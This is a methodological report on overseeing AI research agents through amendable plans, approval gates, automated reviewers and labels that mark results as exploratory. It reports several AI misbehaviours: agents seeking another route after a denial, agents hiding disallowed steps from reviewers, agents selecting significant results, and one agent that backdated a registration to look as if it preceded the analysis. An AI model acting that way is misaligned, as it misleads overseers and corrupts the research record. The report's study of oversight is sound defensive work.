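| Recommendation | Option 2. It measures deception correctly and tests it on data that played no part in the repair. |
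| If nobody answers | The run stays paused. After four hours the request goes to a named deputy. After 48 hours the run ends without a main result. |
| What approval covers | Plan version 1.1 and the attached grader files only, identified by their hashes |

Option 2 needs new scenarios because the plan calls for 400 scenarios per arm in the main test. If the laboratory used only the 200 per arm not yet run, the chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20% would fall to about 64%. A fresh session that has seen no results should prepare the extra scenarios and run the test.

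The request includes Option 1, even though few people would choose it, so that the lead researcher can decide whether to make the repair and not only how to carry it out. The executor that wrote the recommendation had seen the results, so the laboratory could also hide the recommendation until the lead researcher has made a provisional choice.

### Who answers, and what happens if nobody does

The plan should name the person who answers each kind of request, and a deputy. That person needs to understand the measurement well enough to disagree with the executor. Lead researchers often hope for a positive result, so although the lead researcher is the obvious choice in event B, a colleague with no stake in the result could answer part one for changes to the outcome, grader or test.

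If nobody answers a request for approval, the change should not go ahead. Treating silence as consent would let through any request sent overnight, and an executor that controls its own timing could send its weakest requests then. Ievlev and colleagues' system stays paused when nobody answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with an automated reviewer. After repeated refusals by the reviewer, the system asks a person, and if it has no way to do so, it ends the process.

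While it waits, the executor can do work that does not depend on the answer. Event B leaves little such work, because answers collected during the wait would predate version 1.1 and could not be used in the main test. This delay is a reason to name a deputy rather than weaken the default.

When the lead researcher rejects a change, the rejection should describe the effect that is not allowed as well as the particular change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. If the lead researcher rejected only the new grading rule, the executor might reword the prompts to discourage refusals, which would have a similar effect on the counts.

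### Approving one exact change

An approval can become misleading if the executor changes the work after a person has approved it. Suppose the lead researcher approves the repair, and the executor then improves the new grader slightly so that it also passes evasive answers. The log would show the repair as approved even though nobody had approved the grader in use.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents devised training methods to make models safer. An automated reviewer had to approve each method's exact code before training. Any edit to the code cancelled the approval, and methods without approval could not be scored. The agents also had to describe each method in a short paper that they could not change once they had seen results.

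A laboratory can do the same with the hashes in its amendment log. The program that launches the runs compares the current plan and grader with the approved versions and doesn't start any runs if they differ. For event B, the hash has to cover the grader's code, prompt, settings and model version, because a new sentence in the prompt can change the grades as much as new code can.

Approval can also cover a range of actions. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent for an automated laboratory presents a card listing the samples it may use, the objective, the budget and a fixed method. A person approves the card once, and software then checks every submission against it. This works well for routine steps within known limits. It would work poorly for approving "necessary corrections to the grader", because no program could check whether a correction was necessary.

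### How trials and journals approve changes

Clinical trials divide oversight among several bodies. An ethics committee considers whether a change is fair and safe for participants, and a regulator also considers whether the data will remain reliable. A monitoring board sees the results for each treatment arm and advises on whether to continue, but it does not normally approve amendments to the plan. The people who approve an amendment can therefore judge it without knowing which treatment is ahead. The two-part request gives a single approver some of the same protection.

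Clinical trials can wait months for a change to be approved because they often last years. According to *Validation of substantial modification part I*, guidance from the Dutch research authority CCMO, an application can take 21 days to check and 38 to assess, plus 31 if the assessors ask questions, for a total of up to 90 days. If an authority misses its deadline for the initial check, European Union rules treat the application as complete. It then moves on to assessment, but the change still needs approval.

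The Norwegian Medical Products Agency states that the sponsor, the organisation running a clinical trial, must judge whether a change is substantial enough to need approval. A sponsor could therefore avoid review by classing a substantial change as minor, and so could an AI executor that sorts its own changes. Unlike the sponsor, the executor has no legal duty or reputation to discourage this, which is another reason to check a sample of the changes it classed as minor.

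Registered Reports are a closer match for an experiment without human participants. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the paper whatever the results, if they follow the plan. Researchers who want to change the plan must first ask the editor, who can agree, consult the reviewers or require a new submission. If they change it without asking, the journal may withdraw its promise to publish.

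That promise also gives researchers less reason to seek a favourable change, because a negative result will be published too. A laboratory could copy this by committing in the plan to report the main test whatever the result. The editor still depends on the authors to disclose changes, whereas an AI laboratory can set the launching program to block any unapproved version.

### How carefully people review requests

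The largest study of approval appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which justifies the company's decision to have its coding agent send most requests to an automated classifier instead of to the user. Users had rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the low rejection rate does not by itself show that users were careless.

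The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had refused.

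Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people tire of approving commands. However, Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompts at random, and testers with long sessions may have differed from the others. Fatigue cannot explain why testers let about 83% of the dangerous commands through early on. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and a command shown on its own is hard to judge.

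None of the commands was a research amendment. A request to change a grader is rarer and describes something users care about, so it is closer to the plans, which they rejected far more often. But it can also be harder to judge, since the danger in event B comes from how the executor found the fault, not from the repair itself. The study is good evidence against asking people to approve hundreds of small steps, but it gives little indication of how well a researcher would judge five substantial ones.

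### Automated reviewers as a first filter

An automated reviewer does not get tired, so it can read every request before a person does. It could check that the old text comes from the plan, that the counts match the stored grades and that the list of affected runs is complete. It could also return vague requests to the executor, so the lead researcher sees only requests ready for a decision.

Anthropic's earlier article on its classifier gives a less favourable figure than 89%. The company collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, such as by deleting more than asked. The classifier missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier permission as covering the action. The same mistake in event B would be to treat approval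 of the new rule for refusals as approval of any later improvement to the grader.

Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot use them to influence its decision. An automated reviewer of amendments could likewise read the plan, the exact change and the system's records before it sees the executor's reasons. Such a reviewer would still not be reliable enough to work alone. Chen and colleagues report that automated review has approved proposals in which research agents concealed a disallowed step.

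The automated reviewer should therefore be able to reject a request or refer it to a person, but not to approve a serious change. A wrong rejection then causes a delay, and a person can still catch a request that was wrongly referred. That person should not treat the referral as a recommendation to approve, because the request would then in effect get only one review.

### Few stops or many

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for few stops by comparing two reviewers of the same coding agent. The one who receives five requests reads each carefully, while the one who receives three hundred approves the dangerous one near the end out of habit. The paper treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that every trivial request depletes.

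Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared different amounts of intervention in research itself. Their system takes an idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules and scored the papers out of 10, counting a score of 5 or more as acceptable:

| Where the system received intervention | Valid papers from ten topics | Acceptable papers | Share of valid papers |
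|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Three fixed stops | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Three stops before the experiment | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Three stops after the experiment | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Six targeted stops | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Eight stops between phases | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Every stage | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The targeted stops covered the choice of literature, the hypothesis, the design, the analysis, the draft and the final check. On one topic, the system working alone compared eight ways of validating a model and got identical results for all eight, which made the comparison useless. With targeted stops, the system received guidance to check that the methods gave different results, and its new paper reported differences.

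The sample is too small to rank the schedules with confidence. If targeted stops and approval at every stage were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 7 of 8 against 5 of 10 about 15% of the time. Counting the topics that gave no valid paper as failures narrows the gap to 7 of 10 against 5 of 10. The average score was still higher for targeted stops, at 7.27 against 5.19. The paper also gives inconsistent intervention counts. Its table lists 6 for targeted stops and 23 for approval at every stage, while its text gives 19 and 29.

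The experiment also doesn't show that people review better when they are asked less often. Liu and colleagues used scripted interventions, so reviewer fatigue could not affect the results. The script gave expert advice at the important stages, while most of the additional stops in the schedule with the most stops were plain approvals. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good advice at the right moment helps than that extra approvals do harm.

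One argument for more stops is that an executor will not ask about a deviation it has not noticed. Checkpoints that waited for the agents in the AI Village to propose a change would not have stopped them, but a scheduled stop after the pilot could have exposed the missing conditions. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that early and late stops catch different problems. Advice on the design cannot correct a conclusion that is later overstated in the draft, and by then it is too late for advice to supply data that the experiment never collected.

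People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve an agent's actions more often but also interrupt it more often. Interrupting works while someone is watching, but an overnight experiment needs stops that work when no one is.

Past approvals may be a poor guide to which stops to keep. The system in *AutoResearchClaw* has an optional feature that pauses less often at stages where the researcher usually agrees. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of trust. A system that learned from such approvals would stop requesting approval at the stages where the researcher had stopped reading the requests. A safer test is to occasionally add a flawed request to the queue, with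 the launching program set to block it even if approved, and see whether the reviewer refuses it.

For the running example, three scheduled checkpoints seem enough: approval of the plan, a look at the first ten scenarios per arm without the grades, and a comparison of the final report with the plan. Each serious amendment would add another stop. If these stops became frequent, it would be better to pause the whole experiment and rewrite the plan, because a person who has approved ten changes to the same design is unlikely to read the eleventh as carefully as the first. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed and making mistakes reversible, which would leave the reviewer more time for serious amendments.

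## Labelling results as exploratory and testing them again

If the lead researcher in event B chooses to regrade the first 400 answers instead of replacing them, the laboratory has to label the result exploratory. Adding the label takes seconds, but confirming the result takes longer and usually requires new data.

### Four labels

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers declare in advance which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory, and commit to reporting them that way. These two labels are enough unless the plan changes, in which case readers also need to know what the people or agents who changed it had seen.

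| Label | When it applies | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | The original plan fixed the test, including any adaptation rule the executor applied. | Confirmatory |
| Amended before results were seen | Someone changed the test before seeing any results by arm from the data it uses. | Confirmatory |
| Amended after an interim look | Someone changed the test after seeing part of the data it uses. | Confirmatory if a method such as the conditional error keeps the false-positive rate known, otherwise exploratory |
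| Chosen after the results | Someone chose the test after seeing all the data it uses. | Exploratory |

Each result gets its own label. Calling a whole study "preregistered" makes analyses the plan never mentioned seem as credible as the planned ones. If the whole study is instead called exploratory because of one repair, readers will discount planned tests that the repair did not affect. In event A, the main result is still "as planned" after the executor repeats the 12 crashed runs. If the executor then notices that the new method did especially well on scenarios about money and tests those separately, the result of that test is "chosen after the results", even though it appears in the same report.

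### Reporting both gradings in event B

Vaccaro lists four ways to handle a refusal: exclude it, fill in a value, retry the prompt or code it as a separate category. The executor in event B used a different method, counting refusals as not deceptive and keeping them in the totals, which gave z = 2.38. Excluding them would have given counts of 56 of 196 and 36 of 186, and z = 2.11. Both corrections are defensible, but a reader who sees only the 2.38 cannot tell that the executor had a choice, or that the original grading gave z = 1.12. Printing the original result beside the corrected one shows how much the correction changed it.

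Under the option that the executor recommended, the laboratory runs 400 new scenarios per arm. The original plan already called for 200 of these, so the laboratory can put the stored answers through both graders and report three results:

| Result | Scenarios per arm | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original grading | The 400 in the original plan | As planned |
| Corrected grading, z = 2.38 | The first 200 | Chosen after the results |
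| Corrected grading | The 400 new ones | Amended before results were seen |

The corrected grading is exploratory for the first 200 scenarios per arm, because the executor had seen them when it chose the new rule, but confirmatory for the 400 new ones, which did not yet exist. The amendment should name the test on the new scenarios as the main one, because a laboratory that claimed success if either test passed would have two chances of a false positive.

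If the true rates are 28% and 18%, as estimated from the first answers, the test on new scenarios has about a 92% chance of detecting the difference. But the first estimate may be too high, because the executor found the fault while looking into a disappointing count. If the true rates are 28% and 23%, the chance is only about 37%. Failing to detect a difference on the new scenarios would therefore be weak evidence that the new method does not work, and the laboratory should report the estimated difference and its uncertainty as well as the verdict.

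### Why a finished report does not reveal its label

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two times. The researchers asked agents to explore the data, supply "one compelling, defensible finding" for a team's next study, and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

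| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Of these, openings with no concrete reason to doubt it | Of these, openings that gave a corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 10% |

A test fixed in advance would have been significant about 5% of the time. Each agent ran a standard regression and faked nothing. When the researchers ran the saved GPT-6-Luna analyses on new data with no effects, those analyses gave false positives at close to the normal rate. The problem was how the agents had chosen their analyses, which the code does not show.

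Reviewers have the same difficulty. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and reported one. Agents told to hold opposite beliefs began with nearly identical results, but the gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when each chose which analysis to report. Opposing agents also diverged on data that the researchers had shuffled to remove any link between immigration and support for welfare. An AI review passed 86% of the reports and human experts passed 78%. Both saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99, and were asked whether the chosen analysis contained a major error, which most did not.

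Newer agents may be harder to steer this way. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and again found that many agents reported significant results matching their assigned beliefs. No agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. But GPT-6-Luna also found a significant effect in 98% of the trials with no effects, so an agent that resists an assigned belief may not resist a request for a compelling finding.

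There is also evidence that agents sometimes give up attractive claims. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model use to work on the research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents began with more marketable claims but replaced them with negative results when the experiments failed. The researchers searched the logs and code and found no case where an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. Seven of their collaborators had predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking.

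A negative result can also be chosen after seeing the data. One agent searched a model's internal workings for a signal that the model's input data had changed. After several attempts failed, it argued that no such signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap". The other paper's grader thought its results came from post hoc choices. The graders rejected both papers. The study covers only two papers and five runs, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, so it cannot show how often agents behave this way. It does show that a laboratory should label negative conclusions by the same rule as positive ones.

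The difference between the two studies is probably due partly to the instructions. Asking for a compelling finding encourages an agent to report a significant result, while a plan gives it a fixed question to answer. The model and the task also matter. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the most statistically compelling result in data on fast-food restaurants, it usually declined to choose on that basis and showed no sign of selection. The same model led with a significant result in 74% of the simulated trials. A laboratory therefore has to use the plan and the amendment log, rather than the agent's reputation, to decide whether to label a result exploratory.

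### Testing on data that nobody has used

Collecting new data is the simplest way to confirm an exploratory result, and in the running example it takes only computing. Economists studying past growth cannot rerun history, so they need to hold out some of their existing data for the test.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapts Karpathy's research loop to this problem. The agent worked with four files: its instructions, a scoring program it could not change, a single script it could edit, and a log of every version of that script with its score, including versions that failed. Its task was to combine 23 experts' forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into a single, more accurate forecast. Shin ran three separate searches, totalling 661 experiments, on data up to 2016, and then scored each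 winning script once on data from 2017 to 2025.

The table gives each forecast's typical error as a share of the error from simply averaging the experts, so lower is better.

| Search | Error on the data searched | Error on the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 86% | 95% |
| Run 2 | 51% | 81% |
| Run 3 | 81% | 109% |

All three scripts scored better during the search than they did afterwards, and the script from Run 3 turned out worse than the simple average. The search scores did not predict this, since Run 3 had scored better than Run 1. The other two scripts beat the average, but those results are uncertain because the holdout contains only 36 quarters and neither improvement was statistically significant.

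Shin warns that even if the holdout data is kept out of the agent's files, the underlying language model may have learned about those years in training. The log also showed a problem with the instructions, which told the agent not to combine the chosen method with others but encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. All three searches drifted towards other methods as gains became harder to find. Even when a holdout confirms that a script forecasts well, somebody still has to read the log to check that it is the kind of script the researcher asked for.

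A holdout also uses up data, which makes the final test less likely to detect a real effect. When new scenarios are easy to produce, running more of them is usually better than holding some data back.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new data. It relies on restarting the agent with no memory of the dataset, which is impossible with a human analyst. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then restart the agent from its original instructions on some of these subsamples and record whether it chooses the same analysis. If it chooses that analysis more often on subsamples where the analysis gives good results, the results influenced its choice.

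Let $u$ be the p-value that the agent reported. Let $a_1$ be the share of restarts in which it chooses the same analysis when that analysis gives a p-value of $u$ or less, and $a_0$ the share when the p-value is higher. The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not the result is favourable, the correction leaves the p-value unchanged. If it chooses the analysis only when the result is favourable, $a_0$ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

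In the restaurant data, from a study of New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage rise, GPT-6-Luna reported an increase in employment with a p-value of 0.025. Across about 3,000 restarts, it chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. The correction raises the p-value to 0.043. Because the number of restarts was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the result is no longer clearly significant at the 5% level.

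Agents often try to correct their p-values by counting the tests they ran, but the number of tests depends on what they found along the way. In the same restaurant study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave a p-value of 0.053. On subsamples of the data, GPT-6.1-Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194.

In the simulated trials with no effects, replaying GPT-6-Luna cut its false positive rate from 98% to about 5%, but it also reduced statistical power. When the researchers added a real effect that a test fixed in advance would have detected 79% of the time, the replay method detected it 50% of the time.

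The correction rests on several assumptions:

- The researcher wrote the instructions without seeing the data and did not steer the agent afterwards.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people or restaurants, and the chosen analysis would have a valid p-value if someone had fixed it in advance.
- The agent's tendency to favour good results is about the same on small subsamples as on the full data.
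- The agent chooses the same analysis often enough for the researchers to measure that tendency.
- The agent accurately describes what it did and recognises when two analyses are the same.

For event B, running 800 new scenarios is simpler than replay and needs fewer assumptions. The laboratory does not know how often a disappointing count would have led the executor to inspect the grader. In principle, it could restart the executor on subsamples and see when it makes the same repair, but the lead researcher also took part in the decision and cannot be restarted. The experiment is also small, since a tenth of the data would be only 20 scenarios per arm. Replay is more useful when the data are large, an agent worked alone and nobody can collect more.

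### How unusual is the chosen analysis?

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes a different measure, the m-value. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often luck in the data would produce such an extreme result. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often another reasonable analysis would. If $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set, then

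$$m = 2\min\{P(T \le t_0),\; P(T \ge t_0)\}$$

To build the reference set for the immigration question, the researchers ran agents with positive, negative and neutral views and kept the 4,392 analyses that passed review. This cost about $100. The middle 95% of the analyses gave z values from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative effect or a significant positive one. The researchers then compared 897 analyses by 42 human teams with this set. Of the teams' results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had chosen analyses at random from the set.

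A low m-value indicates that a result depends on an unusual analysis, but a high one does not show that the result is true, because every analysis in the set uses the same data. If the first 200 scenarios per arm in event B favoured the new method by luck, they would favour it under most sensible gradings, and z = 2.38 would look typical. The reference set is also partly a matter of choice, and Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme views can make an extreme result look ordinary.

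The m-value also doesn't measure whether an agent selected its result. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna to find the most compelling result on immigration and welfare for a policy brief. It tried six outcomes and led with support for the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate". The m-value was 0.23, which is unremarkable. Yet in restarts the agent chose this analysis in 16% of the favourable subsamples and only 6% of the others, so it had plainly been selecting. Correcting for this raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, and the result remained significant.

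### Does the label matter?

Some methodologists doubt that it matters when researchers chose an analysis. Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it, and that committing to a poor test in advance does not improve that link. Rubin argues in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020) that readers don't need to know the history of an analysis if researchers explain their reasoning, share their data and code, and show that the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses.

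Lakens defends preregistration because it lets readers judge a test's severity. Severity depends on what the researcher would have reported if the data had been different, which the data and code from a single outcome do not show.

Event B supports Szollosi and colleagues on one point. The result labelled "as planned" comes from a grader that wrongly counts refusals as deception, while the exploratory result measures the right thing. A result's label doesn't indicate how good the measure is, so it would be a mistake to treat the four labels as a ranking of credibility.

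Rubin's alternative is less convincing for work done by agents. The immigration brief's result was typical of hundreds of other analyses, so it passed the kind of check Rubin recommends, but the agent had still chosen it partly for its significance. An agent can also give a good reason for almost any analysis in seconds. Rubin's three practices are still worth adopting because they expose weak measures and fragile results that a label would not, but they do not replace a record of when the agent chose the analysis.

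### How labelling fails

Abstracts tend to omit labels. Three of the four agents in the simulated trials corrected their significant results for multiple testing in at least 96% of cases, but no agent gave the corrected p-value in the opening of more than a quarter of its reports. In the rest, someone who read only the opening would have seen just the uncorrected finding. The agent in Fujimura's wetlands study likewise claimed an unsupported improvement in its abstract. A laboratory can reduce this risk by storing each number with its label and having a program reject any summary that prints one without the other.

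The opposite failure is to label everything exploratory. An executor that makes no confirmatory claim cannot fail a test, and reviewers may accept weak work because its claims are so modest. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did something similar, though not to avoid scrutiny. When AI reviewers criticised the soundness of their work, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing better experiments. One grader found that the hedging made it hard to tell what the agent had done. This is another reason for the plan to commit the laboratory to reporting its main test whatever the result. Otherwise a failed prediction could be relabelled as an exploratory finding.

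Holdouts fail when someone consults them more than once. If an executor tries ten useless changes and tests each on the same holdout at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 40%. The executor can use even a "pass" or "fail" to choose what to try next, so after a few attempts the holdout is just more data for the search. To prevent this, the laboratory can keep the holdout behind a program that scores only one final submission and records the result. Shin avoided the problem by assembling the holdout after the searches had ended, so the agents could not consult it.

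## Two research programmes in which AI agents worked under amendable plans

Two projects published in November 2026 used most of these methods together. Agents wrote the code and ran the experiments under written plans, recorded changes as they made them, and had a separate AI session review their work. One project trained language models, and the other measured how well AI auditors find mistakes. Both accounts come from the people who ran the projects. Neither project had a comparison group of agents working without the rules, so the accounts can show which errors a rule caught, but not how many more there would have been without it.

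### What a specification fixes

The *LoopTitan* researchers studied mixture-of-experts language models, which use only a few of their many internal blocks to process each word. Some recent designs run the middle layers twice with the same parameters, and they predict text better than standard designs of the same size. The researchers found that the repetition itself contributes almost nothing, and that most of the gain came from making the network deeper and narrower, which developers can do without repeating any layers. Over 36 days, the researchers and their agents worked through 12 studies and recorded 482 runs, including 31 that failed or were stopped.

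The researchers wrote or approved a specification for every study. Each specification names the models to compare and the only ways they may differ. It lists the settings that all runs must share, with a reason for each, and the settings that may vary, with a rule for each. It also sets the criteria for an answer and a budget in GPU hours (one GPU hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor). In 11 of the 12 studies, the project registered predictions before the results came in.

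Under these specifications, any difference between runs counts as a deviation unless the specification declares it. If a plan lists only what must stay fixed, an agent can change anything else and call the change permitted.

### Four decisions kept for people

The researchers kept four decisions for themselves. They approve new studies and any change to an approved one, including changes to what it compares, holds fixed or lets vary. They decide whether to merge a change into the project's shared files. They approve any batch of runs that would take a study over its budget, counting the hours that failed runs used. And they decide when a study is finished.

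They could also delegate these decisions, so passing a gate did not always mean that a person had checked the work. An agent could merge a change if its task allowed it to, the latest review had approved the latest version, and the change left protected files alone. These files hold the model configurations, the data, the evaluation code and the rules themselves. Under this arrangement, the executor in event B would have had to stop rather than merge the new grader as a minor repair, however trivial it thought the change was, because the grader is evaluation code.

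An agent must also stop when it meets a deviation outside the specification, such as when it cannot hold a shared setting constant without changing the comparison. It then sends the researchers the question, the evidence, at most three options and a recommendation. The limit keeps requests short, but the agent still chooses which options the researchers see. In event B, an executor that offered three versions of the repaired grader would have left out the option of keeping the old one.

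### What the checker does and what the agent must do

Before a run gets any processors, the system records its code version, its full settings, and the hashes of its data and software. Nobody can change those settings afterwards. The rules allow a repeat only after an infrastructure failure, never because a result looks wrong, and every repeat has its own record. They also forbid stopping a run to save budget.

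A program called the checker compares these records with the specification, without relying on the agent's account of what it ran. It reports wrong or missing shared settings, undeclared differences, runs that match no planned model or more than one, and planned models that have no run. Because it examines all of a study's runs together, it can detect a missing run, which most of the AI judges in Waks and Glocker's test failed to do.

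The checker only reports, so the response depends on the agent:

| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Reject changes to files outside the task's scope | Code |
| Fix each run's settings in its record | Code |
| Compare the records with the specification | Code |
| Run the checker before requesting processors and again after launch | Agent |
| Stop runs that break the specification | Agent |
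| Report undeclared differences to the researchers, and first stop the runs if the results could be affected | Agent |
| Stop and ask about deviations outside the specification | Agent |

An agent that ignored a warning would waste computing time and might mislead the researchers for a while. It would have trouble hiding the ignored warning for long, because the records are public and anyone can rerun the checker on them.

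### One study from registration to results

On 3 November 2026 at 10:28 UTC, the project published the specification for a study of network shape, together with four predictions. The researchers then gave the instruction to merge the study's eight model configurations. By 13:42, all eight runs had started and the agent had checked them against the specification. None of the runs failed, and the checker printed "no deviation". Together they used 315 of the 640 budgeted GPU hours, or about five hours per run on eight processors.

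That message means the runs had the planned settings, not that the predictions were right. Five of the study's predictions concerned residual scaling, in which a layer adds only half its usual output to the signal passing through the model. The researchers proved that this is roughly equivalent to starting the layer's output weights at half size and training them at half speed, so they also tested each change separately. They registered two of the five predictions with the study and added the other three after its first results, but before the runs that would test them.

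The table gives changes in text-prediction error, in thousandths of a bit per byte. AdamW and Muon are optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices.

| Registered | Prediction | Result with one seed | Result with all seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | Scaling lowers the standard model's error by more than 2 under AdamW | Held: 4.0 lower | 1.4 lower, within noise |
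| 3 November | Scaling is the largest of four design steps under AdamW, and helps by at least 3 less under Muon | Held in part: second largest, and 3.01 less | 2.7 less, beyond noise |
| 4 November | Slower training alone lowers the error by at least 2 under AdamW, and comes within 2 of full scaling | Held: 2.9 lower | 0.8 lower, within noise |
| 4 November | Smaller starting weights alone change the error by no more than 2 under AdamW | Failed: 2.3 lower | 0.3 lower, within noise |
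| 13 November | Neither part alone changes the error by more than 2 under Muon | Held: 1.0 higher and 0.9 lower | 1.4 higher and 0.4 lower, within noise |

Registering these predictions could not protect them from an unlucky baseline. Three of them compared a new AdamW run with the same single run of the standard model. That run had come out 2.0 worse than the average of three such runs, so everything compared with it looked about 2.0 better than it should have. When the researchers used all the seeds, two successes and the one failure shrank to differences that luck could explain.

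The researchers also replaced the thresholds. They had originally required a difference of 2 between two models, or about 3 between optimizers, based on how much runs had varied under an earlier version of their code. They later repeated some runs with new seeds and registered a single measure of variation for both optimizers. But runs varied about twice as much under AdamW as under Muon, so they switched to judging each difference by the variation under its own optimizer.

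This correction was sensible but data-informed, because the measure of variation came from the same runs that the researchers were comparing. They print the registered verdict beside each new one, as the laboratory in event B should do with its two gradings. Three of the 18 verdicts changed. Two changes help the researchers' argument. The third hurts it, because repeating the middle layers now keeps a small advantage over a deeper network when both use extra computing. At the original computing budget, the comparison that isolates the effect of repetition shows a difference within noise under either rule.

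### An agent that ran its own research programme

*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which one company's model audits work by another company's model. Agents can propose changes to the auditor's rulebook, but only a person can make them. Scripts check the work before a model reads it, and no model can overrule a failed check. If the auditor still objects after three rounds of revision (the default limit), a person decides. Dong and Chen also planted 43 defects in 30 pieces of work for a trial they intended to be sealed. An agent from a second company audited the project and found that the blinding had failed, and they reported the results as exploratory.

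*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how much such an auditor catches. In the main study, the auditor read each program eight times and caught 30% of the defective programs, but it also flagged 16% of the correct ones. An AI agent, Claude, designed the studies, ran them, analysed the results and wrote them up under Dong's direction. GPT-6 Astra, a model from another company, reviewed every report. No person rated or marked anything.

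Dong and the agent registered a plan before each study's first call to a model. They numbered their amendments and noted in each what they knew at the time. One study had at least ten amendments. When they discovered a departure only later, such as a spending limit that the agent had built more narrowly than planned, they disclosed it in the report and did not call it an amendment.

Some amendments repaired faults that a pilot had exposed. In a study of whether auditors can spot false results, the agent had built sets of files meant to be free of errors. The auditor correctly objected that none of the files performed the run described in the report. The agent added the missing script, discarded the pilot readings and required every script to reproduce its log exactly before the study could continue.

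Dong's programme changed the plan for a study of scientific code after the main results were in. The auditor had flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, partly because its instructions described a whole research problem while each program solved only one step. The programme registered a second arm with reworded instructions and ran the auditor again. This time the auditor flagged 36.0% of the correct programs, but the share of defective programs it caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. Dong reports both arms. As in event B, disappointing results led to the discovery of a real fault in the measurement. Running the auditor again tested the repair more fairly than regrading its old answers would have, but the second arm used the same 231 programs, so it could not show whether the improvement extends to others.

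### Late amendments and a false registration

Two amendments were late. The agent saved one in the same commit as the rebuilt test items it governed, so the project's history does not show which came first. It saved the other after two pilot readings that the amendment covered. Dong lists both as errors in the registrations.

In a third, more serious case, the agent computed and saved a comparison, then registered the analysis a day later in a document that falsely presented the registration as coming first. Dong has withdrawn the document. The analysis remains in the paper, with a statement that no registration covers it. An earlier amendment had specified the analysis's basic method, but not three of the additional comparisons.

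The analysis tested whether auditors tend to miss defects when the written task leaves the right answer open. A model classified the task as leaving the answer open for 43 of 68 missed defects and 23 of 53 caught ones, a difference of about 20 percentage points. This is weak evidence even without the registration problem, because the model gave the same classification on only seven of 11 repeated items.

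An earlier version of the comparison had produced a 54-point difference. The agent had prepared 42 of the 53 caught defects without an example of the program failing, and the model answered "cannot tell" for all 42. A rule registered beforehand excluded any comparison in which more than a third of the answers were "cannot tell", so the programme could not use the larger figure.

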